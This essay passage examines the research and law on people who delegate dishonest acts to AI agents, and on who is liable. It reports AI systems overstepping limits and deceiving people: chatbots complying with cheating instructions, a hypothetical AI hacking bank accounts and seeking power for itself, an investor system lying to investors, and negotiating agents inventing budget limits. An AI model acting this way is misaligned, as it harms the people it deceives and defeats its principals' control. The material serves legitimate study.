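The researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others gave the job to a simple program, in one of three ways:

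- *Rules.* They stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- *Training data.* They chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. In one set the reports were accurate, in another they were sometimes too high, and in the third they were always six.
- *A goal.* They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

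A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the last three groups choose whether to delegate or report for themselves. Those who delegated behaved almost exactly like the people in the first experiment.

| How people reported | Honest, in both experiments | People in the first experiment | People in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% | 152 | 205 |
| Through rules | About 75% | 142 | 104 |
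| Through training data | About 50% | 150 | 103 |
| Through a goal | About 15% | 153 | 99 |

The researchers had not expected the drop to 75%, because someone who writes rules still has to specify every lie. Delegating the act seems to make some people less honest even when their instructions can't be vague.

About half of people delegated whichever method was on offer, although the researchers had also predicted that more would do so when the method was vaguer. People don't seem to have sought out the dial as cover for cheating, but many appeared to use it that way once they had it.

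### What the dial shows about intention

The program had no honest way to earn more than 35 cents. A participant who understood this and chose "maximize profit" was like the owner who asks for a rival's customer list, knowing the rival would never sell it. That participant intended false reports as a means to the money, and would have been disappointed by accurate ones. So a person can use a vague goal to ask for a known result without naming it. The shop owner's request for more profit is different, because an agent can meet it honestly.

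Participants may just have been following the dial's labels. Offering profit as a setting makes it look like a legitimate choice, and someone might pick a middle position as a compromise without thinking of it as lying. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", which suggests the original wording was not responsible. But the new labels don't mention accuracy, so they would hardly help a participant who hadn't realized that any weight on profit meant false reports.

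The scoring also matters, because only one of the seven positions counted as honest. People who turned the dial at random would have been "honest" one time in seven, or 14%, which is very close to the actual result. They don't seem to have chosen at random, however. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the research, over 84% cheated, and between a third and a half of these cheated as much as possible. That is at least

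0.84 × 1/3 = 28%

of participants at the profit end of the dial, twice what chance would produce. Their intention is fairly clear, while the middle positions are harder to interpret.

The training-data group may provide better evidence of intention, even though fewer people in it cheated. When the researchers asked a separate group what the program would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. So someone who picks the examples in which every report is six can't easily claim to have expected accurate reports.

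People can also get dishonest results by choosing a dishonest agent. In another study, participants saw the past reports of several human and machine agents and preferred the dishonest ones. They were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. A shop owner could similarly pick an agent because Gray Swan had found that it often cheats, and then give it a prompt with no hint of cheating.

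*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group had to avoid a shared loss, so delegating does not always make people behave worse.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Most people instruct AI agents in words, so Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot. The writers then stated which number they had wanted the agent to report for each roll. Their answers are the most direct measure of intention in these experiments, though some writers may not have told the truth.

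About 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, according to the people who wrote them. That is close to the figure for explicit rules and far below the 85% for the dial, although the writers could be as vague as they liked. So the opportunity to be vague can't fully explain the dial's effect. Perhaps having to write a sentence makes people decide what they are asking for, or perhaps seeing the dial gave some people the idea of asking for profit when they would not have thought of it themselves.

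Independent readers classified 40% of the same instructions as dishonest. Either the readers were too suspicious or some writers hid what they had meant. The task offered only one way to earn more, yet people still disagreed about what the instructions meant.

The writers asked for no more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent. In a second task, participants had to report their earnings, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%, a small difference.

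The agents themselves differed much more. When the instructions called for full cheating on the die rolls, human agents complied 42% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 93%. In the tax task the figures were 26% for humans and 61% for machines. Human agents who refused gave up a bonus they could have earned for doing what the writer wanted. Humans and machines were equally likely to be fully honest in the tax task, each declaring the full income in 35% of cases. Humans who cheated usually hid only part of it, while machines usually hid everything.

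Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 in December 2024 and January 2025. The models are old, so we can't tell from these figures how often a current agent would comply. The findings about the people who write instructions are less likely to be out of date.

### Blame when an AI hacks a bank

If an agent does something wrong while pursuing an innocent-sounding goal, other people have to decide how much to blame the person who set the goal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story about a user, Henry Brown, who asks an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated Henry and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much each was to blame, and how well each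 could have foreseen the outcome. The first 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Henry an average of 45.

The second study divided about 160 people among three versions of the story. In one, Henry orders the hacking. In another, he asks only for money. In the third, he merely tells the AI that he hopes to fund a political campaign, and the AI decides to acquire money and influence for itself.

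| Who sets what | Henry: cause | Henry: blame | Henry: foreseeability | AI: cause | AI: blame | AI: foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry sets the goal and the means | 82 | 87 | 81 | 62 | 47 | 52 |
| Henry sets only the goal | 51 | 50 | 42 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| The AI sets both | 48 | 49 | 41 | 78 | 73 | 69 |

Henry's blame falls by 37 points when he leaves the means to the AI, but some of that drop may come from other differences in how the stories describe him. The version with the explicit order calls him "malicious", and the version with the vague request says he didn't ask the AI to commit any crime.

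Surprisingly, participants on average blamed Henry as much for talking about his ambitions as for asking the AI to make money. They may have objected to his using such a powerful system at all. Or they may have disagreed with one another, since individual ratings varied widely and an average near 50 can result from many high and many low scores.

Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants whether Henry intended the hacking. Their closest measure is foreseeability, but a score of 42 could mean either that participants thought Henry had expected a crime or only that he should have expected one.

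### Other people and parts in the story

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, with another 160 participants. When the AI asked Henry to make money and he decided to hack the bank, Henry's blame score was 94 and the AI's was 26. When the AI told him to hack the bank, Henry's score was 87 and the AI's was 57. So participants blamed whoever chose the crime more than whoever set only the goal, but they blamed a human more than an AI in either position. An AI that set a vague goal for a human scored 26, compared with 50 for a human who set one for an AI.

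None of these studies included a version in which one human sets a goal for another, so we can't tell whether Henry would have received more blame if he had used a human assistant. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes an experiment in which some participants could delegate a task to another person, and others to an algorithm that performed just as well. The results suggested that delegating to a machine may help people escape punishment.

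Another study added the AI's developer to the scenario. If Henry asks only for money and the developer has skipped proper security tests, the developer gets a blame score of 82, the AI 68 and Henry 36. If Henry orders the hacking and the developer has ignored a test showing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, Henry gets 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. The developer's two blame scores do not differ significantly, although participants thought a developer that had seen the warning was better able to foresee the hack, by 81 to 62. They seem to have blamed the developer about as much for skipping proper tests as for ignoring a test result.

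The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that carries out the plan. When Henry asked only for money, his blame rating was 28, compared with 70 for the language model and 79 for the tool. When he ordered the hacking, his rating was 93, and the two parts were rated 48 and 50.

Carro and Lagnado compare these results with the score of 50 in the second study, and conclude that Henry receives less blame when the story includes a developer or splits the AI in two. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the story behind the 50 mentions Henry's political campaign and the later stories don't. The first story also leaves out the campaign, and Henry scored 45 in it. A fall from 45 to 36 in groups of this size could easily be chance, but a fall from 45 to 28 probably isn't.

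If the effect of splitting the AI is real, it is worrying, because Henry makes the same request in both stories and only the description of the software changes. A lawyer for someone in his position could presumably get a jury to hold him less responsible by explaining how many components the system has.

### The chairman and the environment

Psychologists and philosophers have tested more directly whether people think a foreseen side effect is intentional. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second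 story is the same, except that the programme helps the environment.

Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar pattern among 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

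The chairman result has held up in replications. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the study in *Many Labs 2* and found a somewhat larger difference than the original. FORRT's replication-tracking page, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists their replication and one other, both successful. But the effect may not extend to every story or population. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave 416 Iranian students sixteen different scenarios and did not find it. Half the students read about harm and half about help, and with groups that large, an effect as big as the original would very likely have shown up.

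There are several explanations for the difference:

- *Blame.* Knobe suggested that people are readier to blame someone for a bad side effect than to praise them for a good one, and that this affects what they call intentional.
- *The word itself.* *The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”* (2026) examined a large collection of American English and found "intentionally" in positive contexts less than 10% of the time. People often add it to verbs such as "deceive", which already imply intention. So participants who say the chairman "intentionally harmed" the environment may just be condemning him.
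- *Emotion and expectation.* *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* argues that emotion leads people to call the harm intentional, while beliefs about what usually happens lead them to deny that the help was. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* disputes the part about emotion.
- *Ignored reasons.* The philosopher Frank Hindriks holds, roughly, that a side effect is intentional if the person saw it as a reason against acting and acted anyway. The chairman ignores a reason against the harmful programme, but the benefit gives him no such reason to ignore. This is close to Duff's view of footprints in the snow. Cova has challenged it with further experiments.

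The explanation based on the word "intentionally" can't be complete. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the research, reports that people are also more likely to say that the harmful chairman "intended" the result, "decided to" bring it about, and even "knew" about it, although the vice-president told both chairmen exactly what would happen.

### Vague goals and lenient observers

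Together, the die-roll experiments and the story about Henry suggest that someone who wants wrongdoing has two reasons to ask only for profit. A vague goal makes the wrongdoing easier to request, and observers will probably blame the person less for it.

Observers can reasonably blame Henry less than someone who ordered a crime, because his story gives no sign that he expected one. The participants who turned the dial all the way to profit, by contrast, probably knew what they would get. But Henry could have written the same three words even if he had expected a crime, so observers have to guess whether he did.

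Knobe's chairman case suggests that observers care more about what a person knows than about whether he delegates. The chairman too leaves the work to others and says he is interested only in profit, but his vice-president has told him about the harm, and people blame him heavily. A useful test would be to repeat the bank experiment with a Henry who had seen the AI hack another bank the week before and then sent it the same request. If his blame rose from 50 to nearly 87, that would suggest people excuse the original Henry because he didn't know what the AI would do, not because his request was vague.

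In that case, a vague prompt would protect a guilty user only as long as nobody found out what they knew. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. The shop owner's earlier prompts and the agent's activity reports might show that the agent had invented reviews last quarter. An owner who avoided reading those reports for fear of what they might find could still be accused of wilful blindness.

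### What popular judgement can settle

Surveys like these help predict what juries will do. English jurors who are sure that a defendant foresaw a death as virtually certain may still be free to find that he did not intend it. If Knobe is right that blame affects what people call intentional, jurors will be more likely to find intention when they blame the defendant for the death. That might help explain why a jury would convict the bomber of the insured aircraft and acquit the father in the burning house.

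The surveys can't show whether the shop owner intended the agent's side effects. Knobe himself warned that ordinary language is not a final court of appeal, and most people's answers don't fit either side of the philosophical dispute. Both chairmen were sure of the side effect and indifferent to it. Sidgwick would say that both intended it, and Bratman that neither did. Most participants distinguished between them by whether the effect was good or bad, which is a fact about the environment and not about either chairman's mind. (This is less awkward for Duff, who expects "intentionally" to depend partly on what a person must answer for.)

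The finding about "knew" is more troubling for the law than the findings about "intentionally". A judge can tell jurors to ignore the everyday meaning of "intention" and ask only whether the owner realised that fake reviews were virtually certain. But if jurors are more willing to believe that someone knew about a bad result than a good one, their disapproval can also affect their answer about what the owner realised.

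## Liability when the specifier did not know what the agent did

Jurors who disapprove of a harm may be too ready to believe that the defendant knew about it, but sometimes it is clear that nobody knew. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that uses an advanced AI system to handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that people are more likely to sign agreements if it makes false statements about the company's products, so it starts making them. It writes and sends the messages by itself, and nobody at the company reads them.

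Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, it is an offence to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly in order to induce someone to enter into certain agreements, or while being reckless about whether it might do so. The AI system can't commit this offence because it isn't a legal person. The company can, but a court generally has to find the guilty state of mind in some human whose thoughts count as the company's. Other rules make companies answer for crimes committed by people associated with them, but here no person seems to have committed one. (The Commission also assumes that the company "made" the statements, which a defence lawyer might dispute.)

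### Knowledge and recklessness

The employees knew that the system was writing to investors, but not that it was lying to them, so prosecutors would struggle to prove knowledge. But if a manager had suspected the lies and avoided reading the messages for that reason, a court might treat that as wilful blindness.

To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and unreasonably took that risk. The Commission gives several reasons why they might fail. The company was not aware of any particular statement. Its managers may not have foreseen that the system would lie, or may have thought it very unlikely. And if the system had been carefully trained and tested, using it may have seemed reasonable.

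The point about particular statements seems weak. Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking is reckless about whoever is below. Similarly, a manager who realises that some messages may be false is aware of a risk in every message.

Lack of foresight is a better defence, because recklessness in English law depends on what the defendant actually realised. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out. It spread and did about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because they had not realised that the buildings might catch fire. The rule awkwardly favours company managers who never considered whether the system might lie over those who discussed the risk and decided to take it.

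It is getting harder to believe that nobody at a business considered the risk that its AI agent would deceive people. In *The Phantom Agent*, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay describe 100 simulated software-licence negotiations between pairs of AI agents. The agents consistently misrepresented their positions, for example by inventing budget limits, although nobody had told them to. Gervais and Nay argue that such results leave businesses less room to plead ignorance. But bluffing about a budget is milder than lying to investors about a product, and published research shows only that managers could have known of the risk, not that they did.

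Whether the risk was reasonable depends partly on how easily the company could have checked. Suppose that one message in 20 contains a lie and a manager reads 50 messages at random. The chance that none of the 50 contains a lie is

0.95^50 ≈ 8%.

An afternoon's reading would therefore probably have revealed the problem, if the manager could recognise the lies. A manager who realised that the system might lie but did not do this reading would find it hard to defend that choice.

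### Near-certainty at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court's test is whether the defendant foresaw the harm as close to virtually certain, so recklessness is not generally enough to convict. Coco argues that prosecutors may find this hard to prove when an AI system carries out an attack, because such systems can depart from what their users expect. A person who uses a less predictable weapon therefore has a stronger defence.

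One of Coco's examples is a general who uses an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. The weapon mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. Suppose it makes such a mistake in 5% of its strikes. The general could be almost sure that 100 strikes would include at least one mistake, but this is only statistical knowledge, and no single strike was close to certain to go wrong. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and Coco thinks the general could be guilty under that rule.

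Coco also considers filling the gap with negligence, or with strict liability, under which prosecutors would not need to prove a guilty state of mind. Strict liability seems a poor fit for war crimes because it would give the same label to a general who ignored earlier mistakes and to one who had tested the weapon thoroughly and had good reason to trust it.

### The programmer's state of mind in *Quoine v B2C2*

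Civil courts face a similar problem when two programs make a contract and no human is watching. In the leading case, from Singapore, B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange using a program that set prices from market data. As a fallback, its programmer had set it to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, whenever it could not get enough data. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's software cut off the exchange's supply of outside prices. The exchange then automatically closed two customers' positions by buying ether for them at B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether.

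Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them, so in 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, and whether he had meant to exploit other people's mistakes. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 when data ran short, and the majority did not think he had meant to exploit anyone's mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

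This approach suited B2C2's program, which did exactly what its programmer had told it to do. The trial judge had stressed that fact and left open how the law should develop for AI. The programmer chose the number 10 himself, so a lawyer could ask him why. In the investor example, nobody chose the false statements. The developer who trained the system, the manager who bought it and the employee who switched it on could each truthfully tell a court that they had no such statements in mind.

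A court can still apply the Singapore test to an AI agent, but if nobody knew what the agent was doing, the test will always favour the specifier. It would count against a shop owner who discovered the invented reviews last quarter and left the agent running, because the majority considered what the programmer knew up to the moment of the trade.

Lord Mance, who dissented, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought that any honest and reasonable trader who saw them would have known at once that there had been a major error. A court can apply this test however the software reached its decision, so it would also work for an agent that devises its own steps. The test seems fair enough when people only have to give back a windfall. It would be much less fair if it were used to convict someone of fraud, because the court would be punishing them based on what a hypothetical person would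 have noticed.

### Crimes that no person seems to have committed

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch introduced the term "hard AI crime" in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Coco explains it as a case where nobody can trace criminal responsibility to a person's wrongful act. The investor example is a hard AI crime if the company acted neither knowingly nor recklessly.

The broader idea of a responsibility gap concerns fairness as well as crime. Such a gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and no person seems fairly responsible for it. Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), Matthias thought it hard to hold manufacturers responsible for machine behaviour they could neither predict nor control. Society would then have to ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

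In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame programmers who warned of the risk or an officer who did not choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because somebody must be answerable for deaths in war.

Krook applies the idea to a case in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The agent hires people through the freelancing site Fiverr to register a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme has regular gatherings and a small religion, which the agent wrote to inspire its followers. The user returns and is shocked. Krook concludes that the user and the developer are not liable because neither intended a crime, and that the hired workers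 are liable only if they knew what they were part of.

This inference from a lack of intention to a lack of liability is rather quick, because many offences require only recklessness, and some require less. British consumer law, for example, has long made it an offence for a trader to run a pyramid scheme, without proof of intention, though a trader who took all reasonable precautions has a defence. A court would still have to decide whether someone who had typed one sentence was running the scheme. Krook also accepts that the law could apply to such users, and proposes holding them strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.

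The user's ignorance also ends when they come back. If they keep the money and let the meetings continue after that, they do so knowingly, and the case is no longer hard.

The argument that there is a liability gap is more convincing when the wrongdoing is less visible. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks for a comprehensive report on market trends. The agent creates other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user may read the report without learning how the agent produced it.

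### Whether every harm needs a culprit

The Law Commission points out that people and companies already cause some harms for which nobody is liable. For example, a careful driver who has a first, unpredictable heart attack at the wheel may kill a pedestrian without being to blame. The Commission thinks a gap in liability needs filling only if it is unsatisfactory given the reasons for imposing liability.

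Those reasons vary. Investors who have lost money want it back and want the false statements to stop, and neither aim requires finding someone to blame. Penalizing the shop for its invented reviews doesn't require that either. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine businesses that post fake reviews, and it does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. The owner could argue that the agent posted them, but a regulator would probably reply that the agent was doing the shop's marketing.

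Krook worries that without liability there is no deterrent. Deterrence is a good reason to make somebody pay, since a company that has to compensate investors will start reading its system's messages, but it is a weaker reason to convict somebody of fraud.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

People can also be responsible for what they do now because of an earlier choice. Philosophers call this tracing. A drunk driver may be too drunk to steer properly, but we blame them because they chose to drink when they were sober and knew they would be driving home. Gervais and Nay use a similar idea in *The Phantom Agent* when they argue that criminal courts should focus on the decision to release or use an AI system, because that is when a human could be reckless.

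Tracing works only if the risk was foreseeable when the person made the earlier choice. Manuel Vargas shows this in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) with the example of a 15-year-old who deliberately makes himself rude because he thinks girls will like it. Years later, as a manager, he is needlessly cruel to some employees he has to dismiss. His rudeness now comes naturally, and at 15 he could hardly have foreseen that he would one day dismiss anyone, so it is hard to trace his cruelty to a choice he is to blame for.

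For AI agents, the answer again depends on how we describe the risk. If it were enough to foresee that an agent might do something unexpected, we could blame somebody for every harm, but only slightly, because people take that kind of risk whenever they hire staff. If somebody had to foresee that "this system will tell investors that a product is guaranteed when it isn't", the blame would be serious, but probably nobody foresaw that. The most useful description is between the two, such as "this system may say false things because they help it to sell". A company that considered that risk and arranged no checks made a bad choice, even if it could not have guessed what the system would say.

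Even when we can trace the harm to a careless choice, the choice was often only negligent, because nobody foresaw the risk. Tracing the harm can show that the company is to blame without showing that it committed a crime of dishonesty.

Prosecutors do not always trace responsibility for an accident back to earlier design choices. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang report that prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and warn that blame may fall on whichever human is closest to the accident. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found that the designers of the car's software had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The designers could easily have foreseen that pedestrians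 do this.

### Standards that do not depend on intention

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin propose not relying on intention in these cases. AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention might shield the people who use them from liability. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold those people to objective standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care or, in some cases, strict liability.

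Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. This protects people who might otherwise be afraid to discuss public affairs. A language model has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin compare a false statement it generates to an injury from a badly designed product. They would ask whether the businesses involved had taken sensible steps to reduce the risk, such as filtering the model's output.

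This seems right for defamation, where the usual remedy is money. But they also mention a standard under which people are presumed to intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. In criminal law, that standard could make a careless mistake count as fraud, much as the abolished rule in *DPP v Smith* could make one count as murder.

American courts have started to treat AI systems as products. *The Phantom Agent* discusses *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a mother sued after her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a chatbot and killed himself. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the main claims to go ahead, focusing on the chatbot's design and whether the company could have foreseen the danger. Nobody had to show that the company or the chatbot intended harm. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict.

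### Treating the agent's conduct as its owner's

Gervais and Nay prefer to build on the law about employees and other human agents. An employer usually has to compensate people for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. They argue that a business should be liable for harm its AI agents cause in much the same way, and that it should bear more of the risk when it gives an agent more discretion.

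Holding an owner responsible for what an AI agent did is harder when the wrong requires dishonesty. In *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), a couple renovated a house in San Francisco and sold it. The husband, who had managed the work, hid serious defects from the buyer. His wife did not know, but she was legally responsible for his fraud because the two were business partners. Her liability depended on his having committed fraud. If an AI agent had written a false description of the house, and the law did not recognise the agent as knowing anything, there might be no fraud for which its owner could be liable.

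*The Phantom Agent* proposes that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Courts would consider whether the system chose its own methods, kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles, encouraged people to rely on it, was hard to explain, and operated in a high-risk area such as finance. The investor system probably meets most of these conditions, so a court could find that it had deceived investors and make the company pay. Gervais and Nay do not think the same finding should be enough for a criminal conviction, because they fear that stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far would damage the credibility of criminal law.

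Roman law offers an older, less severe model. Mukherjee and Chang describe how it dealt with enslaved people who ran businesses for their masters. Enslaved people were not legal persons, but a master could give one of them a fund to manage. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, and liable for other deals only up to the value of the fund. By analogy, the law could limit an owner's liability to the budget they gave the agent, unless they had ordered what it did. But agents can do harm far beyond their budgets. The Qwen agent's invoices to strangers came to about 40 times the money it started with.

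### California and Texas

Two American states have recently taken opposite approaches. In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, enacted by AB 316 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has applied since January 2026.

A Canadian case illustrates the defence that worried legislators. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee mentioned the case in *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of a bill to rule out this defence, but found no example of a defendant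 who had won with such an argument.

The law applies only to civil cases, and the person suing must still prove every part of their claim. In a fraud case, that includes showing that the defendant had the necessary state of mind. Business groups feared that an early version would stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about the AI, so legislators added a clause that lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

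That clause still allows part of the forbidden argument. A shop owner in California can't argue that "the agent did it by itself", but can still argue that "nobody could have foreseen that it would do this". The second argument is about what a sensible owner could have known, not whether the agent is to blame, but it becomes more plausible the more independently the agent behaves.

Texas has made intent part of the violation. Its *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Some prohibitions, such as the one on building a system to violate constitutional rights, apply only if the forbidden aim was the person's "sole intent". Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and must first give the person 60 days to correct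 the violation. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be corrected.

Suppose an employer in Texas tells an agent to find job applicants who will stay for at least five years, and the agent rejects most women under 35. The employer did not ask for this and does not know about it, so there is no intent. Under the Texas code, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. The code probably does not apply here, though other anti-discrimination laws may.

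If the employer finds out and keeps using the agent because it saves money, a court would have to decide whether foresight amounts to intent, since the act's definitions do not include "intent". American constitutional law suggests that it does not. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for government jobs when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The law would foreseeably keep women out of the best posts. The Supreme Court upheld it because the state had adopted it in spite of its effect on women, not because of that effect. If Texas courts followed that approach, an employer could know that its agent was disadvantaging women and still not legally intend to discriminate.

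The "sole intent" rules are narrower still. They would not apply to a developer that builds a system partly to make money and partly to violate people's rights, because it has two intentions. Few companies would probably break such a rule. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which created these provisions, lists protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" among its purposes, but rules that apply only to deliberate wrongdoing are poorly suited to that purpose.

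The approaches differ most clearly when we compare a shop owner who did not know about the invented reviews with one who was sure the agent would write them.

| Approach | Owner who had no idea | Owner who was sure |
|---|---|---|
| English criminal law on fraud | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Ayres and Balkin's duty of reasonable care | Liable if a reasonable owner would have prevented the reviews | Liable |
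| Gervais and Nay's attribution | Probably has to compensate customers | Has to compensate customers, and may be guilty of a crime |
| California's AB 316 | Can't blame the agent, but can argue that the reviews were unforeseeable | Can't blame the agent, and can't credibly call the reviews unforeseeable |
| An intent rule like those in Texas | Not liable | Depends on whether foresight counts as intent |

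No court seems to have convicted anyone yet of a crime that an AI agent devised without their knowledge, so the entries for criminal law are predictions.

### What is lost when the law imputes an intention

Under attribution, both owners may have to pay customers the same amount. That is acceptable, because the customers lost the same amount either way. It is much harder to justify a court declaring that both owners intended to deceive the customers.

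Such a declaration has practical effects. Kate Bartenwerfer, the wife in the San Francisco case, went bankrupt with her husband. Bankruptcy normally cancels debts, but American law makes an exception for money obtained by fraud. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that she still had to pay, although she had not known about her husband's lies. Insurance policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended, so if customers persuade a court that a small shop intended to cheat them, its insurer may refuse to pay and the owner may not have enough money to compensate them.

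Imputing intention also weakens the incentive to behave well. If an owner will count as a fraudster whether or not they knew about the reviews, they have less to lose by leaving the agent running once they find out.

Gervais and Nay would reply that courts already infer and impute intentions, but the two are different. If a jury wrongly infers that the owner meant to deceive customers, the owner can produce old emails or the original prompt to show the mistake. If the law imputes the intention, this evidence is irrelevant, because nobody is claiming that the owner had that intention. A bank or a future employer could then no longer conclude from a fraud conviction that the person was willing to cheat.

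Legislators can avoid this by writing offences that describe what the person did wrong. Since 2011, it has been an offence in Britain for a company to fail to prevent people who work for it from paying bribes on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. Prosecutors don't have to pretend that its directors wanted the bribes. Abbott and Sarch prefer new offences of careless design, testing or use to punishing AI systems. Gervais and Nay suggest making it a crime to create certain unjustified risks with an AI system, even if no harm follows. Under such offences, prosecutors in the investor example could charge the company with what its managers did, which was to let a system write to investors without adequate checks.
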